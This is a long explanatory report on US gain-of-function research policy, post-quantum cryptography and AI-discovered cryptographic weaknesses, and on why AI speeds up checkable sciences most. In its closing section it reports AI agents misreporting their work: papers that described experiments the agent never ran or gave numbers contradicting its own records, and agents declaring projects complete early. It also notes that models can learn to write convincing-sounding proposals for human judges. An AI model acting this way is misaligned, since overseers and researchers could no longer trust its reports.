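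In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier calculated that an infection in his ten-person laboratory would spread beyond the first person less than once every 33 billion years. The table shows how he reached this figure. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) objected to every step.

| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
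|---|---|---|
| None of the 11 infections involved a virus, and the rate should be per worker | About 14 | Viral infections have occurred in high-containment laboratories in other countries, and many go unreported |
| Airtight cabinets, experienced staff, working in pairs | 10 | Some allowance is fair, but the figure is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3 | The accident records already include vaccinated workers, so this counts the protection twice |
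| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | The drugs may not work against an altered virus |
| Infected staff would give off less virus | 100 | The true figure is probably 5 to 8, even if the vaccine and drugs work |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the figure, and it assumes that somebody notices the exposure |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Scientists did the experiments because they expected ferrets to be a guide to people |

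Multiplying the reductions gives about 40 million, which accounts for the whole difference between the estimates. Quarantine and reduced viral shedding together contribute a factor of 10,000, and Fouchier had no direct measurement of either in an accident of this kind.

The record of no viral infections is compatible with a rate not much lower than the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. If the true chance were 0.15% per laboratory-year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. They also cited the laboratories of an NIH institute, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work at biosafety level 3, or about 1% per full-time worker per year.

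Fouchier also multiplied the effects of his safeguards together as if they would fail independently, but drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, quarantine would divide the overall risk by about nine instead of 100, and the workers who missed quarantine would miss the drugs too. The safeguards in Rotterdam also would not protect people elsewhere if somebody sent out live virus by mistake. In three CDC accidents in 2014, staff moved material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless or did not know what else was in it.

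Fouchier's figure is not believable as a probability. Even a one-in-a-million chance that he had overlooked a way for the virus to escape would matter far more than the risk he calculated, as with the wartime calculations about igniting the atmosphere. But his laboratory had better protection than most, and he was right that an average covering many laboratories and pathogens might not apply to it. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range probably overstates the risk there, though it may be more realistic for a laboratory with ordinary precautions.

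They also disagreed about how deadly an escaped virus would be. Fouchier argued that the 60% figure overestimated H5N1's death rate because people with mild infections rarely see a doctor, and that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there was little evidence of many uncounted mild cases, and noted that in 2011 Fouchier had called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

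If his later view is right, the research is safer but also less useful. If, as Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed, only a quarter of the viruses that spread between ferrets were also dangerous to people, the risk would fall by three-quarters. But health officials who used the results to identify threatening viruses in nature would be wrong three times out of four.

The government commissioned its own study from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%. The article doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, which is a chance of roughly 3% a year. Gain-of-function research might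 therefore increase the natural risk by anywhere from almost nothing to about a quarter. More than a year of professional analysis had narrowed the range, but it had not settled whether the research was worth doing.

### From the 2017 framework to the executive order

The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for proposed research likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Klotz and Koblentz called the principles reasonable but thought the process could be stronger, and noted that it had taken six years of debate to develop. One weakness was that reviewers saw only the proposals the funding agency sent them, and it sent very few.

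Covid-19 then brought the subject to public attention. NIH had helped pay for experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the pandemic began, and people still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory there. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the pandemic and concerns about the Wuhan studies had led to a new policy in May 2024. The policy combined the rules on dual-use research with those on pandemic pathogens and, according to NIH, covered many more agents than the original 15. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

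Agencies were due to start applying the 2024 policy on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to replace it within 120 days. According to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH would meanwhile end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for it everywhere else. The White House had promised the new restrictions within a few months, according to Reason (2025). They took more than 14 months, leaving scientists under the suspension without finished rules.

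### The policy of July 2026

The replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It has the date 20 July, although the White House released it on 28 July. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research by two tests, and research must meet both. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

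1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. weakening the immune response to it, or the protection that a vaccine gives;
3. making it resistant to drugs or other useful measures, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, easier to transmit or easier to disperse;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

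The work must also be capable of seriously harming society, for instance by overwhelming hospitals or causing large losses to farming.

The seven outcomes are almost the same as those in the 2012 policy. Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of them go back to the Fink report. The main changes are that the outcomes now apply to every biological agent instead of a fixed list, and that the government refuses to fund research that meets both tests.

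| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Meets both tests | Banned |
| Could potentially meet both tests | Allowed only after independent review |
| In a country of concern, or outside the United States by an institution or person of concern | Banned |
| Could reasonably threaten health, safety or security, in another country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work |
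| Purely computational | Allowed, unless it involves an entity of concern |

A single government-wide body will review the borderline projects. It will include specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement and should normally make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. Under the 2017 framework, reviewers could decide that a dangerous experiment was worth the risk. The new body must make sure that a project won't become a dangerous experiment, so the applicant's safety plan has to change the experiment itself. According to a footnote, reviewers should also weigh any contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm, but the policy does not explain how this fits with a ban.

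Scientists and their institutions have several new duties:

- Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the research meets, or might meet, the definition.
- If it might, the scientist must analyse the risks and benefits with a committee of at least five experts at the institution. If the agency is considering funding the project, they must also write a full assessment and a safety plan.
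- If funded work may have crossed into the banned category, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.
- The institution must appoint an official who certifies applications, train its researchers every year, and report similar work that it carries out with other money.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and up to five years of future life-sciences funding. Every award must also make compliance a condition of payment, so anyone who lies about it can face a fraud claim. The review body may audit up to a quarter of applicants' statements that their projects are not covered by the rules, and the rest will depend on the applicant's word and the funding agency's own check.

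The exemption for computational work lets a scientist design a novel biological agent on a computer without this review, although anyone who wants federal money to make the agent must apply. The exemption protects much harmless modelling, but a dangerous design is easy to copy and send to a laboratory that the policy does not cover. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor AI and biology.

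The largest gap is research at companies that receive no federal funds for the life sciences. The government only encourages these companies to check their research, while an institution that takes such funds must check all of its research, whoever pays for it. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require a new law.

### What agencies have done since

The policy gave agencies until 18 October to create the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance for institutions and the list of entities of concern. It gives agencies until 16 January 2027 to issue their own detailed guidance, and institutions until the same day to set up their committees.

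NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, kept all the projects the agency had flagged on hold until it had rules of its own. In August NIH proposed a separate policy on laboratory safety. In November the government issued new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* report listed by Homeland Security Newswire. By early December the deadlines for the review body, the list and the guidance had all passed, but agencies do not appear to have announced any of them. If so, institutions have about six weeks to comply with requirements that nobody has fully explained, and some scientists have been waiting since the spring of 2025 to learn whether they can continue.

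### Supporters and critics

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, argues that some research is too risky to do at all. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition of this kind and adds that every scientist should weigh the risks of every experiment, whether or not the rules cover it. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such experiments, welcomes the review of borderline cases because no list could cover everything biologists might try. He also approves of making the lead scientist responsible, since that person knows the work best.

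An older ethical argument also supports a ban. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) applied the Nuremberg Code, the principles for human experiments that came out of the trials of Nazi doctors. They argued that researchers may put lives at risk only if the benefit outweighs the danger and no safer method could provide it. On this view, a scientist who wants to make a virus more transmissible must show that safer research could not help as much with vaccines.

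The American Society for Microbiology, which represents many of the scientists affected, thinks the categories are so broad that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat disease (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). He supported raising standards abroad. *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports similar worries about preparedness among infectious disease experts.

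Even some people who want strict rules dislike the wording. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive". For example, researchers often adapt a human virus to mice to test vaccines. This changes which species the virus infects, which is one of the seven outcomes. The government's funding decision then depends on whether reviewers think the work could seriously harm society. A scientist who can't predict the reviewers' answer may not apply, especially when a wrong guess could cost the institution five years of funding.

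The better buildings and training that Segal proposes would reduce accidents, but they wouldn't stop someone from misusing a published result. The ban addresses both risks for research that depends on federal money, but it also gives up whatever that research would have discovered. The policy would be easier to defend if agencies published worked examples of what they will and won't fund.

### Control through licences in the Netherlands

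European Union rules on genetically modified microorganisms apply to laboratories regardless of who funds their work, and the riskiest projects need government consent before they begin. Fouchier's laboratory therefore answered to the Dutch authorities as well as to its American funders. He reports that Dutch inspectors visited the laboratory and that the CDC inspected it every three years.

The rules on genetic modification mainly concern accidents, so in 2012 the Dutch government used export-control law to limit the spread of Ron Fouchier's H5N1 results. It treated his paper as an export of sensitive technology and required him to get a licence before *Science* could publish it. He applied under protest and received the licence. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds.

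The Dutch system covers privately funded research, which the American rules leave out. But the export licence came after the experiment, when refusing it could only have limited who learned the details. In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a framework that covers both accidents and misuse and asks governments, funders and scientists to consider the risks from the planning stage onwards. The framework is voluntary, and the WHO cannot inspect a laboratory without the country's permission.

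### Are the accident records any better?

The new American review body will have to compare risks and benefits with the same shortage of data as Fouchier and his critics. In 2004 and 2005 a supplier accidentally sent thousands of laboratories test samples containing H2N2, the influenza virus that caused the 1957 pandemic. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* found no infections among the few workers it covered, but concluded that the risk of catching influenza in a laboratory was unknown. A later review, *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, found a "clear but small risk" from laboratory accidents.

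American reporting of laboratory accidents may improve. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* explains that institutions must currently report significant accidents within 30 days, and possible exposures in the two highest levels of containment immediately. These rules cover only research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. In a draft open for comment until 19 October, NIH (2026) proposed to extend the rules to research with natural pathogens that cause human disease, and to require reports of every incident in the two highest levels. The rules would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

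To work out an accident rate, analysts need to know how many accidents happened and how many hours people spent on each kind of work. Incident reports do not contain those hours. Analysts also need to find infections that nobody noticed, but Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out in 2015 that many high-containment laboratories did not routinely test their workers' blood for signs of past infection.

Records from other countries can be much worse. Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old researcher at a plague institute in the Siberian city of Irkutsk, died on 2 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *The plague may have escaped from a lab in Siberia* reports that the authorities put about 200 of her contacts under observation. According to Rasmussen's *The Plague That Never Wasn't* (2026), Russia told the WHO that she had died of pneumonia of unknown cause and that there had been no accident. Outsiders cannot tell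 whether to count her death as a laboratory infection.

Some of this ignorance will remain, because nobody can run an experiment to measure how often a new virus would start a pandemic. But without any scientific advance, laboratories could record working hours, store blood samples from their staff and report near misses. The American government has issued five major policies on this research since 2012, yet a reviewer still could not say with confidence how often workers in high-containment laboratories catch influenza.

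## Cryptography: a defence prepared before the threat

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved that a large quantum computer could break the main systems for exchanging secret keys and signing documents electronically. Nobody is known to have built such a computer, but standards for systems designed to resist one have been freely available since August 2024. The atomic bomb, nuclear power and altered influenza viruses all arrived before the means of controlling them. Cryptographers prepared the defence first, although many organisations have still not installed it.

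### Public-key cryptography and its two uses

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a secret key first, for instance by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this, now called public-key cryptography. Each person has two keys, a public one that anybody can use to lock a message and a private one that unlocks it. RSA, the best-known system, followed in 1977. It works because a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in any practical time. The key's owner publishes the product and keeps the primes secret. A private key can also produce a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key. When a browser connects to a bank, it uses public-key methods to agree on a secret key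 for the session and to check that the site belongs to the bank.

An encryption system can hide a patient's records or a terrorist's plans. The research behind it is also dual-use, because a faster way to factor large numbers would advance number theory and help people read others' messages. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Cryptographers trust a system mainly because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, so a ban on studying attacks would also remove most of the evidence that a defence works.

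### American attempts at restriction

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was used to little outside research on cryptography. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private individual, warned a professional society that publishing papers on the subject might violate arms export laws. Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference that autumn so that he would bear the legal risk. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew it within months after protests. The NSA then settled for a voluntary scheme for researchers to show it their papers before publication. Secrecy would probably not have worked for long. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, had discovered the main ideas by 1973 and told nobody outside government,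 but American researchers found them independently within four years.

Export controls lasted longer. In the 1990s American companies could generally sell encryption abroad only with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found one such key in three and a half hours using about 250 workstations. Foreign companies were already selling stronger products, and online shopping needed encryption that worked. Daniel Bernstein had sued as a Berkeley student for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled that his code was protected speech. The government dropped most of the controls in January 2000. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still supported the weak keys and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using one.

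### What Shor proved

Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15:

1. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the same four again, so the pattern repeats every 4 steps.
2. Half of 4 is 2, and 7² is 49.
3. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5.
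4. The factors of 15 are therefore 3 and 5.

Some starting numbers fail, but trying another usually works. For a 600-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer could find it efficiently. A closely related calculation breaks Diffie and Hellman's method and the elliptic-curve systems common in newer products.

The theorem showed exactly which cryptographic systems would fail, and it did not apply to systems based on other kinds of mathematics. Some of these alternatives were older than the threat. Robert McEliece built a public-key system from error-correcting codes in 1978, and at about the same time Ralph Merkle devised signatures based on hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly.

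Nobody could tell from Shor's result when the danger would arrive, and engineers have had to keep revising their estimates. In 2019 a team including Craig Gidney of Google estimated that breaking a standard RSA key would take about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under one million.

### An open contest to find replacements

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had good reason to choose the replacements in public. In 2006 it had approved a random-number generator that the NSA had helped to design. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had built a back door into it, and NIST withdrew the generator the following year.

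In 2016 NIST asked cryptographers worldwide for public-key systems that could resist quantum computers. It received 82 entries, of which 69 met its requirements. The entrants had to publish their designs in full, and their rivals then tried to break them. Rainbow, a signature scheme, was already a finalist when Ward Beullens showed in February 2022 that he could recover a key over a weekend on a laptop. That summer Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, which had survived more than four years of review, in about an hour on a single processor core. Almost nobody depended on either system yet, so the attacks did no damage.

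NIST published three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where it is hard to find the grid point nearest to a given position. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions, and Bernstein was one of its designers.

Thirty years had passed since Shor's theorem, 22 of them before NIST's contest began. NIST could have started sooner, but it would have had fewer schemes to choose from, because ML-KEM derives from a lattice problem that dates only from 2005.

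Nobody has proved that the new systems are secure either, and AI has become one of the main ways of testing them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional standard. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that HAWK had passed two years of expert review before an AI model, working largely alone for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in it. Recovering a key for the smallest test version had required about 2⁶⁴ operations, and the attack reduced this to 2³⁸, roughly 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme.

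The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that an attack like this is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. Small theoretical speed-ups are harder to check. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green also argues that there could have been no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing its new ones.

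On 30 November Anthropic published a less reassuring result about the lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It had found a quantum method that solves some lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, notes that an attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Even so, Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose repeating patterns keep keys short. Three companion papers strengthened the case for lattices without that structure.

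Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes the advice of more than 20 outside cryptographers who reviewed the work. They recommended continuing the switch, because a much smaller quantum computer would break the older systems. They also favoured hybrids, which combine two systems so that an attacker must break both, and asked NIST to standardise more designs based on different mathematics.

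### The disclosures of December 2026

Two days later, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to the new standards faster. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that this guidance did not describe any algorithm as broken.

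Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supported the warning. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He said it was unexpected but broadly within the scenarios the agency had considered, and that people should not worry about their bank accounts.

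On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they were the source. In their joint statement on OpenAI's website, they said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

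The new standards rest on different mathematics, so they protect against these weaknesses even though the weaknesses are unrelated to Shor's theorem. Preparations for quantum computers thus turned out to be useful against a threat that nobody had specified. This was partly luck, but it also supports the reviewers' advice to have several unrelated systems ready, since the next weakness might be in lattices.

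Secrecy has a clearer purpose here than it had for the H5N1 papers. Once organisations have replaced a weak system, details of how to break it endanger only old messages that someone has stored, whereas a recipe for a dangerous virus stays dangerous. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how urgent the problem is. Weeks of secrecy about the lattice papers had already fed false rumours that RSA was broken, and the mathematician Elliot Glazer called the delay shameful. The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

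Secrecy also leaves other countries dependent on what American companies choose to tell them. In Global Times' *Chinese cybersecurity expert*, published after the joint statement, Chinese researchers complain that many Chinese firms have only restricted access to the leading foreign models and that asking about security can get an account suspended. Such a country may not be able to decide when to repair its own systems.

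### Why the switch is slow

The December warnings led several companies to bring their plans forward. Cloudflare (2026), whose network handles a large share of the world's web traffic, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years. The NCSC kept its dates. Whitehouse considers them sufficient but wants organisations that can move faster to do so.

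| Who must switch | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| Cloudflare | 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| American national security systems | New purchases from 1 January 2027, and old equipment that cannot switch retired by 2030 |
| Other American federal systems | The most important by 2030 for exchanging keys and 2031 for signatures, the rest by 2035 |
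| British organisations | Highest-priority systems by 2031, everything by 2035 |

The dates for other federal systems come from Matishak and Martin's account of an executive order signed in June. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives a single federal deadline of 2030, probably the first of these dates.

Progress so far has depended mostly on who has to act. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that 73% of browser connections to Cloudflare use post-quantum encryption, but only 18% of origin servers support it. Origin servers are the machines where websites run, so a message that is well protected on its way to Cloudflare may be poorly protected between Cloudflare and the website. A few companies make nearly all browsers and can update them automatically, while each website's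 owner or hosting company has to update its own servers.

Most of the protected connections still use older signatures to prove a site's identity. Post-quantum signatures are large and could increase the opening exchange to about 15 kilobytes, enough to cause a noticeable delay. Cloudflare plans to use a new kind of certificate in which one signature covers a large batch of sites.

Equipment is harder to change than websites. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that the parts of a device that check its basic software may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Organisations also have to find everywhere they use cryptography. In LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, Whitehouse compares the task to preparing for the Y2K bug, when programmers had to correct dates in software around the world before 2000. Unlike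 Y2K, the quantum threat has no fixed date. A G7 working group found in June that many organisations still ignored the threat or gave it too little money, according to CyberScoop.

Delay is already harmful because spies can record encrypted messages today and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years an organisation needs to finish switching, and *z* the years until somebody has a suitable quantum computer. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some secrets will come out too early.

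Suppose a hospital must protect its records for 10 years, will finish switching encryption in 9, and faces a quantum computer in 12. Any records it sends between years 2 and 9 will become readable while they are still sensitive. Finishing three years earlier would reduce those seven years of exposed records to four. Exposure can therefore begin well before the quantum computer exists, and organisations can shorten it only by installing the defence.

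This delay resembles the one over workers' compensation, which American states took decades to adopt even though they had foreign laws to copy. More research on lattices would do little to help a hospital that has not yet listed its equipment. Purchasing rules are more useful, because they require suppliers to include the new systems before anyone has to pay to replace the old ones.

### Could biologists prepare in the same way?

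Shor's theorem showed cryptographers precisely which systems were vulnerable, decades in advance. Virologists have no comparable theory for predicting which altered viruses would cause a pandemic, and Fouchier and his critics differed by a factor of about 40 million in their estimates of the risk from one laboratory.

Since 1994, biologists have held open contests in predicting the shapes of proteins. A contest like NIST's, in which everyone attacks the proposed defence, is harder to hold in biology. Breaking SIKE produced a paper and some code that threatened almost nobody. The equivalent test of a vaccine would be to create a virus that escapes it, which is one of the outcomes listed in the American policy of July 2026. Researchers can study fragments of a virus or its harmless relatives, but these give weaker evidence about how the real virus would behave in people.

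Vaccines are also slower to test and distribute. A cryptographer can check an attack within hours, and a browser maker can then send a correction to hundreds of millions of computers. A vaccine needs trials with volunteers, and nobody can measure how well it prevents a disease that does not yet exist.

Some biological defences resemble cryptography more closely because they can be prepared before a threat appears. A good air filter removes particles whether the virus they carry is known or new, and engineers can measure its performance with harmless dust. Advocates of differential technology development often favour defences of this kind. Deployment would still be a problem, as it is now for cryptographers, because somebody has to pay for the filters and install them in each building.

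## AI speeds up some sciences more than others

Anyone could check the AI-found attack on the HAWK signature scheme by running it, but no program can similarly confirm that a treaty would prevent a war. If AI helps mainly with problems whose answers a computer can check, it will speed up the sciences that were already fast and leave the study of institutions further behind. But it might also help the slow sciences a great deal by making cheap experiments possible for the first time.

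### The largest advances so far

The most striking results of late 2026 are in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A referee would have needed almost three years to read the first version at 50 lines a minute, 40 hours a week.

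A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the choices. Fifty choices allow more than a thousand trillion combinations. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of choices, and had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

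Medicine is also progressing, but more slowly. In about 18 months, the company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug, rentosertib, that blocks that protein. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with the placebo. Each group had only about 18 people, and the trial mainly tested safety, so doctors need larger and longer trials to know whether the drug works. AI cannot yet shorten the months it takes to see whether a patient's lungs get worse.

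### Why checkable answers speed up AI

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model can practise on millions of problems without a person reading any of its answers. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, predicted in its August 2025 *Research Update* that models trained this way would be better at tasks a program can score than at other tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

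A reliable checker also helps after training, because a model can make many attempts and keep only those that pass. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success. With 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, and Lean will pick out the valid proofs. Now suppose people judge 500 policy proposals, of which five are good. If they recognise all the good ones but also accept 5% of the bad ones, they will accept about 30 proposals, and only one in six will be good. More attempts don't improve that ratio. If the developer then trains the model on the judges' decisions, the model may learn to write proposals that sound convincing.

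Automatic scores can mislead even in programming. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on 18 tasks from real software projects. About 38% of its solutions passed the projects' tests, but none was good enough to use without further work, often because of poor documentation or missing tests. Lee (2026) argues more generally in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that AI benchmarks use well-defined tasks with easily verified answers, while much human work is poorly defined and hard to verify.

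A proof checker meets several of Spescha's six conditions, because its tests are fast, cheap and can run in parallel, and its results are far more trustworthy than a reviewer's. AI therefore helps most in fields that already met those conditions.

### How AI performs on open-ended research

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks that are hard to score. They measure a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person would take to do it. On their tasks, which are mostly software, the length of task that models can complete half the time has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and it now reaches up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, but they remain weaker there. Newsroom America's *METR's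 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, for example, that models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and that models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

Both examples matter for governance, because someone who assesses a new technology has to decide what to test and which arguments to believe.

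A team based mainly at Princeton University tested AI agents, which are models that can use a computer and work through many steps alone, on whole research projects. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team gave the agents the main questions from two unpublished papers on AI and six days to work on them. The papers' human authors then reviewed the results. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the reviewers scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

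The agents easily read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments. But they abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. Each spent less than half of its $3,000 allowance for using AI models, and one declared the project complete seven hours early. The team acknowledges that its test covered only two papers, and that the reviewers knew an AI had written the work and may have favoured the approach they had taken themselves. Some team members were also known for doubting that AI research would soon automate itself. Developers have released stronger models since the test.

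The physical sciences have the same difficulty. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine AI agents on research questions from scientists at American national laboratories, in subjects such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. Each agent wrote 15 follow-up papers. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. AI therefore helps most with the parts of each field that can be checked, in the natural and social sciences alike, and mathematics and computing have more of these.

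### What happens inside an AI company

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete real research tasks without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks, so they may overlap.

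| Type of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

These figures only partly fit the idea that AI is good at whatever a computer can check. Agents did worst at writing the code that runs finished models, even though programs can test much of it, and did fairly well at communication, which has no automatic score. The size and complexity of a task evidently matter too. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers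 choose to delegate.

Infobae reports that 27 of the 28 OpenAI researchers who answered one question would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. But when asked about the central ideas behind two recent models, most said people had come up with them. The exceptions were researchers working on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, who had developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent.

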